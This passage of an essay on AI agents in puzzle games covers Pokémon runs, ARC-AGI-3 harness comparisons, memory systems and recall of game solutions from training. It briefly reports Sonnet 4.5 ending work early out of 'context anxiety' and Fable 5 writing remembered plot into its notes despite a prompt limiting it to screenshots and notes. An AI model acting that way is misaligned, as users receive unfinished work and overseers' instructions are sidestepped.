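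An earlier run is even harder to diagnose. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, the second run ended after 35,000 actions because Claude 3.7 couldn't work out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. It kept walking in circles, entering the same buildings and complaining that the game might be broken. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* gives the same reason. A commenter instead blames the notes, saying that by the end they were almost entirely false and kept sending Claude to the southern wall of Cerulean City. The commenter calls this the first run, but seems to mean the same one, not counting an initial test. Claude may have failed to see that Bill mattered, or false notes may have kept it from looking for him. Clearing the notes and continuing from the same point could have shown which explanation was right.

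A nearby goal can also distract an agent from a distant one. In March 2025, GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red* described how Claude found the way out of Cerulean City after tens of hours, then jumped down a ledge back into the city to talk to a character outside the gym. Claude had almost certainly spoken to that character already.

Opus 4.7 was quicker to leave a place when it got stuck, which viewers saw as both a strength and a weakness. In a dark cave called Rock Tunnel, it ran into trouble and left to get Flash, a move that lights up the cave. Flash would have helped a person, but the harness was already highlighting the tiles the model could walk on, so it made no difference. The model also spent many steps travelling back and forth between dungeons that it could have finished one at a time.

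Still, leaving an obstacle and coming back later sometimes works. Opus 4.5 spent about four days outside one gym, part of that time trying to cut through the roof, before it gave up and went to the Rocket Hideout. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it almost immediately found the small tree it had to cut down. Nothing it did in between was needed to find the tree. The most likely explanation is that its history no longer contained days of failed attempts on the roof.

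An agent wastes time if it leaves a room that has everything it needs or stays in one that lacks a necessary tool, so it can't follow a simple rule about when to quit. For each obstacle, a record of what the agent has tried and what it still lacks would help it decide whether to stay.

### Did Claude fail to see the switches, or fail to think about them?

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got stuck in Victory Road, and viewers disagree about why. The main explanation is that neither model could see the switches. On this account, Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle only by pushing the boulder to every tile it could reach. That method takes longer with each new puzzle, and Claude began to doubt that there was a switch.

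A commenter disagrees. Opus 4.6 could tell that the switch tile looked different from the others, and sometimes wrote that it might be a switch. At other times it mistook the tile for an item, which it tended to ignore, or dismissed it as floor decoration. It rarely looked for the right tile before it started pushing the boulder, and when it did plan to, it soon turned to a ladder or something else. The commenter thinks this was mostly a failure of reasoning and strategy. They also attribute it partly to visual memory, because a child who has got this far in the game knows what an item looks like and can tell that the tile isn't one.

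Opus 4.7's success partly supports the first view, since it could see the switches easily and finished the game. But it differed from Opus 4.6 in more than vision. Seeing and remembering the switch also wasn't enough in one puzzle, where Opus 4.7 took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left, even though its notes and a stored screenshot both showed a switch in that direction.

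The deleted note is probably the most useful evidence here. If a written description of the switch helped Opus 4.6 with later puzzles, then much of its trouble was in recognising the tile, and a line of text could partly make up for that. This would be easy to test by giving Opus 4.6 the description again and preventing the model from deleting it. The account doesn't mention anyone doing so.

Other incidents are somewhat easier to classify:

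| Incident | Most likely fault | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in the mansion can't work out which barriers its switches move, and writes down wrong answers | Linking cause and effect | Whether it saw the barriers correctly each time |
| Opus 4.7 takes a locked door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt and can't find a use for the Card Key | Perception | Why it didn't reject the idea, since a conveyor belt makes no sense there |
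| Gemini 2.5 Pro spends 16,403 turns before it wins the badge connected with a lighthouse in *Pokémon Crystal* | False assumptions | Whether it ever considered the alternatives |

Gemini 3 Pro, run in the same harness as the older model in the third case, also assumed at first that the pits in the lighthouse were dangerous. Unlike the older model, it tested that belief. When it ran out of safer ideas, it stepped into a pit, which turned out to be the way through.

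### What improved between versions?

By the viewers' accounts, each Opus model noticed sooner than the last that something wasn't working, though according to the main account, this is hard to measure and Opus 4.7 was a bit more stubborn than 4.6. The models' vision improved a great deal. Their notes improved too, and Opus 4.7 used its notes to solve the same boulder puzzles several times. It also got better at remembering to do things. After it narrowly lost to the final opponent, it bought healing items, and in the deciding battle it remembered that it had one that could revive a fainted Pokémon.

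*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes Claude's progress to several small improvements rather than a big leap in intelligence. Better vision removed the last obstacle.

The step counts can't show how large the improvements were. Opus 4.7 could queue up longer series of button presses in a single step, so its steps covered more ground. One commenter suspects that it pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. The harness changed in other ways as well:

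- For Opus 4.5, the developer stopped the navigation tool from walking onto the arrows by accident, and delayed the screenshot until the player had stopped moving, according to a change list that Levine, another viewer, quotes. Both changes made the Rocket Hideout easier.
- For Opus 4.7, the developer added tools for zooming in on the screen and for saving screenshots.
- Over time, the developer removed the second model that watched for loops, along with some hints about the pictures and general advice.

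Nobody seems to have run the older models in the newest harness, because a full game takes too long and costs too much. Each model's longest attempt is also a single run, so luck matters. Opus 4.7 happened to throw away the item that teaches Dig, a move that takes the player straight out of a cave. Earlier models used Dig when they got confused, and lost their progress on the puzzles by leaving. One viewer thinks this was a serious problem for them, while another thinks Opus 4.7 would only have lost some time if it had had Dig.

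The accounts also come from people watching for entertainment, who are more likely to write about a four-day attempt to cut through a roof than about an ordinary afternoon. They are therefore good evidence that these failures happen but poor evidence of how often. All the models also knew a good deal about the game from training. And viewers may be too quick to assume that a model gets stuck because it lacks something. One reader commented under the 2025 post that, at eight or nine, they couldn't leave the first room of the game because the exit is a carpet that the player has to stand on and press down.

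The Gemini runs are a slightly cleaner comparison because both models played *Pokémon Crystal* with the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about 60% fewer tokens. Anthropic later reported that Claude Fable 5 finished another game in the series, *Pokémon FireRed*, from screenshots alone.

### How often do agents get stuck?

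*OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in which the agent has to discover how its environment works, comes closer to giving a rate. The paper classifies by hand the faults in 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 runs, the agent settled on a poor strategy too early and didn't test alternatives. In 27, it had gathered the relevant information but failed to retrieve it or give it enough weight. In 13, it repeated actions despite feedback from the environment that they were invalid. Many runs had more than one fault. The figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents make the same mistakes and still succeed.

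*UltraHorizon* (2025) calls the first of these problems "in-context locking", meaning that an agent holds on to its early assumptions and habits. As evidence, the paper reports that the entropy of GLM-4.5's output fell as episodes went on. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many continuations and low when it strongly favours a few. A fall is expected if the agent is stuck in its early habits, but also if it has learned how the game works, so it is weak evidence on its own.

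Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, tried to detect the problem while the agent is still playing. Their system, PoS, keeps a structured description of the world, together with a list of what the agent still has to find out and a list of what it still has to do. The model updates these after every action, and a separate check looks for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed. PoS then calculates a health score over the last K updates:

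H = 1 − P · max(S, R)

P is the share of the items on a list at the start of that period that remain unresolved throughout it. S is the share of updates with no progress. R measures how often the relevant part of the world returns to an earlier state. PoS calculates the score for each of the two lists and uses the lower one. If an agent has had one unfinished job throughout the period (P = 1), has made no progress in nine of ten updates (S = 0.9), and keeps returning to the same situation 60% of the time (R = 0.6), its health is 0.1. When the score falls to a set threshold, PoS treats the agent as stuck and identifies one of three patterns:

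| Pattern | What happens | What PoS does |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The world stays the same | Discourages the action that isn't working |
| Cycle | The agent keeps returning to earlier states | Breaks one of the repeated moves |
| Drift | Things change, but not the thing that matters | Directs the agent back to the unfinished job |

The small model that believed it couldn't move would count as static, and Claude's repeated fainting at Mt. Moon as a cycle. Some of Opus 4.7's errands look like drift.

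On RCA-100, a set of tasks about diagnosing faults in computer systems, PoS detected that Kimi-K3 was stuck in 74% of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 53%, but Kimi-K3 got slightly more of the diagnoses right. Getting stuck is evidently common, and it matters less than whether the agent recovers.

ALFWorld, the set of text-based household chores, is the closest of the four benchmarks to a puzzle game. These are the shares of tasks completed:

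| Setup | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62.7% | 81.3% | 93.3% |
| PoS | 88.8% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| PoS without the check for contradictions | 73.9% | 91.8% | 94.8% |
| PoS without detecting and fixing stuck agents | 73.1% | 88.8% | 92.5% |

Both parts helped every model. Qwen3.7-Plus, which did worst with the full history, gained by far the most from each. When the model was the same, instructions fitted to the pattern also worked better on all four benchmarks than a general prompt to recover.

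PoS might not have helped Opus 4.5 when it was stuck in Silph Co. In tasks like these, a language model judges whether an update counts as progress, and gathering useful information counts. Searching one more floor could easily pass as progress, at least until the agent had been round the building a few times and the measure of repetition rose. PoS also keeps the agent on the same unfinished job while it recovers, which doesn't help if the agent has picked the wrong job. And on the fault-diagnosis tasks, Qwen3.7-Plus used about five times as many tokens with PoS as with the full history, mostly to maintain and check its beliefs.

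## How much depends on the memory setup rather than the model?

In ALFWorld, switching from Qwen3.7-Plus to GLM-5.3 helped slightly more than adding PoS, leaving little for PoS to improve. How much an agent gains from better memory evidently depends on the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, one model's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when only the harness changed.

### Games without instructions

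ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) describes the benchmark as hundreds of handmade, turn-based environments with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can move in four directions, click on a cell, undo or reset, though some games allow only some of these actions. The public games have six to ten levels each. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. In later levels, the player must coordinate several ghosts to hold switches open.

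Since the player sees the whole grid at once, these games seldom require remembering something like a key in another room. The agent mainly has to remember how things behave. It may need to combine a rule it discovered in the first level with other rules in the sixth.

The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline. If people need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the level scores

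S = min((h/a)², 1.15)

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of an agent that scores 1% for a level because it takes 100 actions where people take 10. Later levels count for more, with the sixth worth six times as much as the first. In a six-level game, an agent that finishes two levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores 3/21, or about 14%. If it takes twice as many actions as people do on those two levels, it scores under 4%. An agent that forgets a rule therefore loses points even if it eventually wins, because rediscovering the rule takes extra actions.

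At launch, people could solve all the games, and frontier models scored 0.26%. (Solving a game isn't the same as scoring 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.)

### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Like other recent models, Astra writes private reasoning before each reply, and the harnesses treat this reasoning differently.

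The Standard harness sends earlier observations and the model's visible replies back to the model, but discards its private reasoning. When the history passes 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages. The prompt invites the model to include notes for later turns in its reply, and a note lasts as long as the model keeps restating it.

The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer built. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations instead of cutting them off.

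In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports these results for the semi-private set, whose games it doesn't publish. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost, to the nearest $1,000 | Adapter cost, to the nearest $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
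| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did far better at low effort with the Adapter than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Extra thinking helped a lot with the Standard harness, where the model lost its earlier thoughts, but hardly at all with the Adapter, where it kept them. OpenAI noticed something similar with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent less time on each move once it no longer had to work out the game again. The Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Adapter.

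ARC Prize compared Astra's action count on each level with the median for the players who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. With the Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96.0% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level.

Poor note-taking doesn't seem to explain the lower Standard scores. ARC Prize singled out Astra's notes for their precision and density. The model invented a shorthand for each game, as in these examples:

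| Note | What it records |
|---|---|
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | A plan: three changes, in order, to the mechanisms with colours 8 and 10 |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)` | Which cell to click for each operation |
| `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` | The time, the player's position, that it is carrying nothing, and its direction |

The plan is a stored intention, and the third note records that something was absent, a kind of detail agents often leave out. But a note contains only what the model selected at the time, and the Adapter preserves much more.

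### Was it the reasoning or the compaction?

The Adapter preserves the private reasoning and summarises old turns instead of deleting them, and Astra's scores don't separate the effects of these two changes. OpenAI also reports only the combined effect in its own test, where GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with both settings on.

If Astra writes no private reasoning at the no-reasoning setting (the bottom row of its table), the Adapter has none to preserve, and the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% would have to come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. Without private reasoning, the model may reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. This might explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort in the Standard harness.

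In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate the changes by running Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games. The Adapter also lacks the Standard prompt's invitation to take notes, so Lencevicius treated the invitation as a third component.

| Harness | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: invites notes, deletes old turns | 18.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
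| Invites notes, summarises old turns | 100 | 100 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Summarises old turns, no invitation | 18.1 | 100 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter: summarises old turns, keeps reasoning, no invitation | 100 | 100 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns instead of deleting them recovered 86% of the gap without preserved reasoning. Removing the invitation to write notes then lowered the score by 27 points, and preserving the reasoning raised it by 36. Notes and preserved reasoning may partly serve the same purpose, since both carry forward what the model has concluded. Nobody ran the setup with both, which would have tested this.

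These figures are very uncertain because they come from one counted run per game and setup. Two runs of FT09 in the same Standard harness scored 58.2 and 18.1. Lencevicius also replaced one run after changing the length limit for summaries. Counting the original run instead would cut the share of the gap due to preserved reasoning from 57% to 35%. The Adapter was already known to help in the games tested. The gain from summarising is the firmest result because it was large in three of the four games, but its exact size isn't reliable.

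In the benchmark's published runs of the same Gemini model, the harness also mattered more late in a game. On the first two levels, the model cleared 83% of the levels it reached with the Standard harness and 94% with the Adapter. From the fourth level on, it cleared 58% with Standard and 84% with the Adapter. The gap would be expected to widen if the Standard harness were losing old discoveries, but the evidence is weak because each run can fail at most one level and later levels are harder anyway.

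### Keeping everything in a searchable log

Fox and colleagues tested PRO-LONG, a memory setup in which the harness writes every action, the resulting board and the model's summarised plan to a log file, which the agent searches with code. The comparison agent has the same model, the same tools and a large context window, but no such log. It constantly wrote notes and saved boards in its own files.

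The log raised GPT-5.5's score from 24.0% to 41.2% on the 25 public games, with at most 500 actions per game. Across the three models tested, it added between 15.7 and 21.0 percentage points.

The log was useful only if the agent could search it well. These are GPT-5.5's scores with the log as Fox and colleagues added tools:

| Tools | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Also searching for words and patterns | 27.2% |
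| Also running Python | 38.3% |
| Also writing and editing files | 41.2% |

When the agent could only read the log, it did no better than the comparison agent, which had every tool but no log. With Python, it could filter the log for moments when the score changed, or check whether its theory of a game predicted every board so far. A puzzle agent could use the same approach to list every object it had seen but never picked up.

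The agent's own notes added little once it had the log. When the harness wiped all of its other files after every call, its score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%, while the comparison agent's fell from 24.0% to 19.9%. Reducing the context allowed before compaction from 244,000 tokens to 64,000 also didn't hurt the agent with the log, but the agent without it got steadily worse.

The benefit varied by game. In a maze where the player moves two blocks at once, the agent with the log scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without it averaged 34.2%. Both agents did well in SB26 and CD82, where the board shows most of the rules. Gemini scored below 7 in both games with the Standard harness. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that deleting old turns and reasoning can cause failures even in games that need little memory.

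A harness can also improve scores in ways that have little to do with memory. In the harness described by *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games, compared with its official 13.3%. Retained reasoning and compaction raised the same model's score only to 38.3%, so much of the remaining gain probably came from letting the agent write and run code that simulates each game.

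### Better models in the same setup

The Standard harness also allows the opposite comparison, with the memory setup fixed and the model changing. These are scores on the semi-private games in 2026:

| Model | Reported | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
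| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% |

(The first score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the one for Opus 5 from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the last two from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.)

The setup wasn't perfectly constant. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, the default prompt began to invite notes explicitly around the time of that model's test. But Opus 5, Astra and Fable 5.2 all came later, and the score still rose by 51 points from the first of these to the last, so better models clearly get much further with the same poor memory.

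They haven't closed the gap, though. ARC Prize's *Results* lists best scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.7% for Fable 5.2, which are about 30 and 17 points higher than their scores in the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon drops the most, from 97.5% in the Adapter to 49.8% in the Standard harness. The choice of harness also changes which model ranks first.

PRO-LONG shows a similar pattern with a good memory. Fox and colleagues gave both models the same log and 500 actions per game. Claude Fable 5 scored 82.1% when they counted the better of two runs of each game, and GPT-5.5 scored 60.1% when they counted the best of five.

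In its April 2026 guide, Anthropic reports results from outside games, on BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find hard-to-locate facts on the web. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was. With the same setup, Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic takes this as evidence that its models have learned to choose what to remember. Sonnet 4.5's flat result does suggest that a larger budget helps only if the model can make use of it. But the Opus models may also be better at searching the web, so we can't attribute the whole 41-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to better summaries.

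A memory folder raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, a related test. So a model that gained nothing from more compaction could still gain from files it chose to write and reread, though the two results come from slightly different tests.

The Pokémon notes show a better choice of what to remember. Sonnet 3.5 noted in one of its files that Caterpie "is a caterpillar Pokémon that does not have poison". Opus 4.6 wrote that in mazes with spinning floor tiles, different entry points lead to different destinations, so the agent should try them all. The first note repeats something a character said, while the second gives the agent a method it can use in new mazes. Anthropic, which sells the models, chose these examples, so they illustrate the improvement without measuring it.

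### Are designed memory systems needed?

Fox and colleagues call the choice of what a harness saves and how it loads that information "particularly consequential" for long tasks. Developers of memory systems such as Mem0 and A-MEM build components to make those choices. The opposing view is that such components compensate for weaknesses the next model won't have.

Anthropic makes the second argument from experience. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work early when it believed its context window was nearly full, a behavior the company calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, so Anthropic built a coding harness that cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a handoff file. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and the company removed the resets. But its first attempt to simplify the harness radically hurt performance. When it removed parts one at a time, it found that a separate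 planner and checker still helped, though the checker helped mainly on tasks at the edge of what the model could do.

The open-source competition on ARC-AGI-3 also gives some support to simple harnesses. ARC Prize reports that the winning agent in the first round of prizes deleted its oldest messages and kept only its instructions and recent history. Its developers, Tufa Labs, found that handmade tools hurt performance, and credited better base models and image input. The third-place agent scored highest with all its optional components switched off. But the winning agent did have a small designed memory. Lencevicius notes that it carries a structured note from turn to turn, covering the world, the goal and open questions.

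*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder credits the result to a combination of many design, inference and training choices, so the score doesn't show how much the files contributed.

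Most of these results suggest that agents don't need elaborate memory. PRO-LONG's harness doesn't select what to store, and its prompt is about 30 lines long. A rival harness with a prompt of around 600 lines and two subagents scored 45.1% with the same model, about four points more than PRO-LONG, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. In *EMemBench*, A-MEM helped two weaker models but made little difference to GPT-5.1. Given only the full history, GPT-6 Astra earned two thirds of the points in Jericho's games.

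The memory setup matters even for strong models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 are among the strongest available, and they still lose 17 and 30 points in the Standard harness. No model can reread text that the harness has deleted. The Provider Adapter is also a memory setup, one that the developer built and the model learned to use. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view and with summaries of long conversations. Part of the gap may therefore come from putting a model in conditions it wasn't trained for, rather than from the lost information alone.

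The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended the Standard harness as a fair way to compare models without provider-specific settings. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the Adapter scores are more relevant to someone building a puzzle agent, who doesn't have to delete the history.

A separate experiment by Lencevicius shows that the facts most at risk are those the agent can't look up again. In short artificial episodes, the agent encountered a fact and, many routine steps later, had to pick the matching option out of ten. By then the harness had dropped the early turns. When the agent could look the fact up again, gpt-6-luna, a cheap OpenAI model, and Claude Haiku 5.5 were each right in all 200 episodes. When it couldn't, gpt-6-luna was right in 15, about what guessing would give, and Claude Haiku 5.5 was right in none because it didn't choose an answer.

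With summaries and an invitation to take notes, gpt-6-luna did much better on facts that it had worked out from clues than on facts that it had simply seen:

| How the agent learned the fact | Fact still in the summary or notes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worked it out from clues | 92% | 92% |
| Saw it directly | 38.5% | 43% |

This was an exploratory result from one small model, but it is a bad sign for puzzle agents, because the key in the drain is something the agent only saw. The model in the experiment knew exactly which fact it was missing. The agent in the storeroom with the magnet doesn't, so it may not think to go back and look again. A harness could easily reduce the risk by prompting the model, at each compaction, to list every object it has seen and not yet used.

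## Do agents solve the game or recall it from training?

The facts in Lencevicius's artificial episodes appeared nowhere else, so a model that failed to recall one could only guess. In a famous game, a model can forget a clue and still know the solution from a walkthrough it read in training. Much of what agents achieve in the official *Pokémon* games seems to come from recall of training data, although the strongest models also solve some games that have no published solution.

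### Knowing about magnets and knowing the walkthrough

An agent can use pretrained knowledge in two ways to solve a puzzle. It can use general facts to connect two things it has seen, such as the magnet and the iron key. It can also follow a memorised solution and take the magnet from the storeroom to the drain, even if it never noticed the key. In the second case, the agent can skip recording, keeping, retrieving and linking observations, and its log will end with the same actions as if it had done all four.

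An agent could solve one puzzle in *Pokémon Red* either by recalling the solution from training or by connecting clues in the game. Thirsty guards block the way into Saffron City until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 knows this solution before it starts the game. An agent that had seen both the guards and the vending machine could also work it out from the guards' thirst. If GPT-5 brings the guards a drink, we can't tell from the action alone whether it recalled the solution or worked it out.

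To find out how much models know in advance, Ashok and colleagues wrote 100 short questions about how to progress in each of four games. Two are official. The other two, *Pokémon Brown* and *Pokémon Prism*, are ROM hacks, which fans make by rewriting an official game's code, maps and story. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Game | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 31B |
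|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Red* (official) | 100% | 97% | 92% | 60% |
| *Crystal* (official) | 100% | 93% | 94% | 61% |
| *Brown* (fan-made) | 29% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| *Prism* (fan-made) | 29% | 16% | 15% | 16% |

The questions were of similar kinds for all four games, so the drop is most likely because the fan-made games have far fewer guides online. Some of the correct answers about the fan-made games may be guesses based on the official ones.

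The same agent also got much further in *Red* than in *Brown*. On the first frame of *Red*, it planned to trigger a scene with Professor Oak by walking out of town. Within 100 rounds, it had chosen a Pokémon, won a battle, reached the next city and started back to the professor with a parcel. In *Brown*, the player meets the professor in the neighbouring town, and the agent never left the first town.

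Even in *Red*, the agent lost track of where it was in the story it remembered. When it returned to the professor's laboratory, it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon, although it already had one.

### Claude and the parcel

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, with a "minimal, vision-only harness" that provided raw screenshots but no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game state. Earlier Claude models had struggled with *FireRed* even with more help. The announcement doesn't give the number of steps or specify what memory the harness provided.

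*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes an independent attempt at the first part of the game. Its writer, Qingze Hu, built a harness of about 800 lines that sent Fable 5 the current screenshot and the model's own notes at every turn. Every 20 turns, the model summarised the recent history and the harness discarded the original, so the notes and summaries were the only long-term memory. Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. The result supports Anthropic's claim but doesn't confirm that the model can finish the game, because it comes from a single run that stopped at 2,000 turns.

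Hu then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and start a battle. It added that it should then collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop in Viridian City and bring it back to the professor. The game had not yet mentioned any of this, and a shop clerk did not hand over the parcel until turn 219. Hu was also using a Chinese translation of the game, so the English name could not have come from the screen.

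Under the prompt, the model was supposed to rely only on the screenshot and its notes, not on what it remembered about *Pokémon*. But the model could write a remembered plot into its notes, where it counted as a permitted source. A stricter rule probably wouldn't have worked either, because, as Hu points out, a model needs prior knowledge even to recognise a dialogue box.

### What does this do to a claim about memory?

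An agent can complete an errand 200 turns after writing it down without relying on episodic memory. Fable 5 kept its note about the parcel, but the note didn't record anything that had happened in the game. If the harness had deleted it, the model could probably have written it again from training. The observation-behaviour gap is undefined here because the plan came before the observation.

Finishing *FireRed* is therefore weak evidence that an agent can remember clues. Recalling facts that no guide could contain is better evidence. After the gym battle, for example, Fable 5 noted that its main Pokémon was running low on uses of its moves, and that it should avoid fights until it reached the next place to heal. How many uses were left depended on how that episode had gone. A fair test of episodic memory would score the agent only on such facts.

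A mistake in a later run shows how much of the model's planning could come from training. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu) reports that the model wrote down a series of errands before the game introduced them. In its notes, the model also called the game *Pokémon Ruby* throughout. *Ruby* and *Sapphire* share most of their story, so the plan still worked, but the model never checked which version it was playing.

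Models also differ in how much they recall from training. Hu found in *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* that Kimi K3 could recall only the outline of the game, while Fable 5 could recall it almost scene by scene. If one model gets further in *FireRed* than the other, that may be partly because it recalls the guides better.

### The same model in an unfamiliar game

Hu, in *The Brave Wanderer*, next tested Fable 5 on *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a ROM hack from January 2026 that is probably too new and obscure for the model to have memorised. The table compares 2,000 turns of each game:

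| Measure | *FireRed* | *Team Rocket Edition* |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, as playing time for a person | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Tokens the model wrote | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Updates to its notes | 68 | 66 |

The model updated its notes about as often in both games, but it made about a third as much progress in the unfamiliar one.

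It also failed to make a simple connection between two observations more than 1,100 turns apart. At turn 456, it stood in front of a building it thought looked like a Pokémon Center, then walked on because it was looking for a warehouse. At turn 1,570, it received a task involving a chef at the island's Pokémon Center. It wrote the task down but returned to its base, and at turn 1,968 it was still guessing how to get to the Center.

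The model recognised the building when it saw it, but its later notes didn't include the location, so at least part of the failure was in recording or keeping the observation. Hu, however, thinks the bottleneck is turning images into a map, rather than memory.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a walkthrough, because the two games have different maps. Hu acknowledges that the opening maze in the ROM hack is much harder than the first town in *FireRed*. In *Pokémon Crystal*, an official game with plenty of guides, Fable 5 failed to cross one early route in three attempts over 763 turns. Hu takes this as a sign that the model remembers *Crystal* in less detail, but an awkward map could equally explain the failure. The ROM hack is also partly familiar, since the player's base is a warehouse from *FireRed* and the model remembered the original's password doors.

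### When an agent knows what to do and doesn't do it

Test material in a model's training data is called contamination. *FlashAdventure* checked for it by asking two models ten questions about five of the benchmark's games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of contamination. GPT-4o gave three answers that were partly right or mixed with invented details. For example, it correctly mentioned a boy on Main Street and a newspaper the player could get, but suggested buying the newspaper from a shop instead of getting it from the boy.

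In one of the three cases, GPT-4o failed to act on what it knew when it played the game. The question was apparently about a tent in *Camping Room Escape*, which the player can enter to find a sheet of paper. The researchers call this failure a knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) defines the gap as a model's inability to use its knowledge of a task, or of the consequences of its actions, when acting. An agent with this problem might write that the magnet could lift the key and then walk past the drain.

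The tent is weak evidence for such a gap, because it is one partly correct answer and anyone might guess that a tent can be entered. In a clearer example from *VideoGameBench* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick wrote that the door was to the bottom left of its character, then kept pressing "down" without lining the character up with the door, even though the earlier frames available to it showed that this wasn't working.

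*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) measures the gap between knowing and doing by testing them separately in 19,663 situations from text games, customer service and other tasks. In each situation, a model answered factual questions, such as what the agent was carrying or whether its last action had worked, and was separately asked to choose the next action. GPT-6.1 chose correctly 88.4% of the time. In 85% of the cases where it chose wrongly, it had answered every factual question correctly.

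GPT-6.1 made 85% of its wrong choices in situations where it had every fact right. But it had every fact right in 94.3% of all situations, so most of its errors would fall there even if misreading had no effect. It chose wrongly in 10.5% of those situations and in 29.9% of the others, so misreading a situation evidently still matters a great deal.

A model can also have the facts it needs but lack a subgoal. On the household chores in ALFWorld, giving a fast model called JEV its next subgoal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while giving it extra facts added at most 5. This resembles what happened when *FlashAdventure*'s harness gave Claude subtasks. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also finds that agents in grid worlds often represent relevant information more reliably than they act on it, but its measurements don't identify the cause.

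Checking for contamination is complicated because an agent may have memorised a game's solution and still fail to carry it out. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the game is new to the model.

### What happens when the words are new too?

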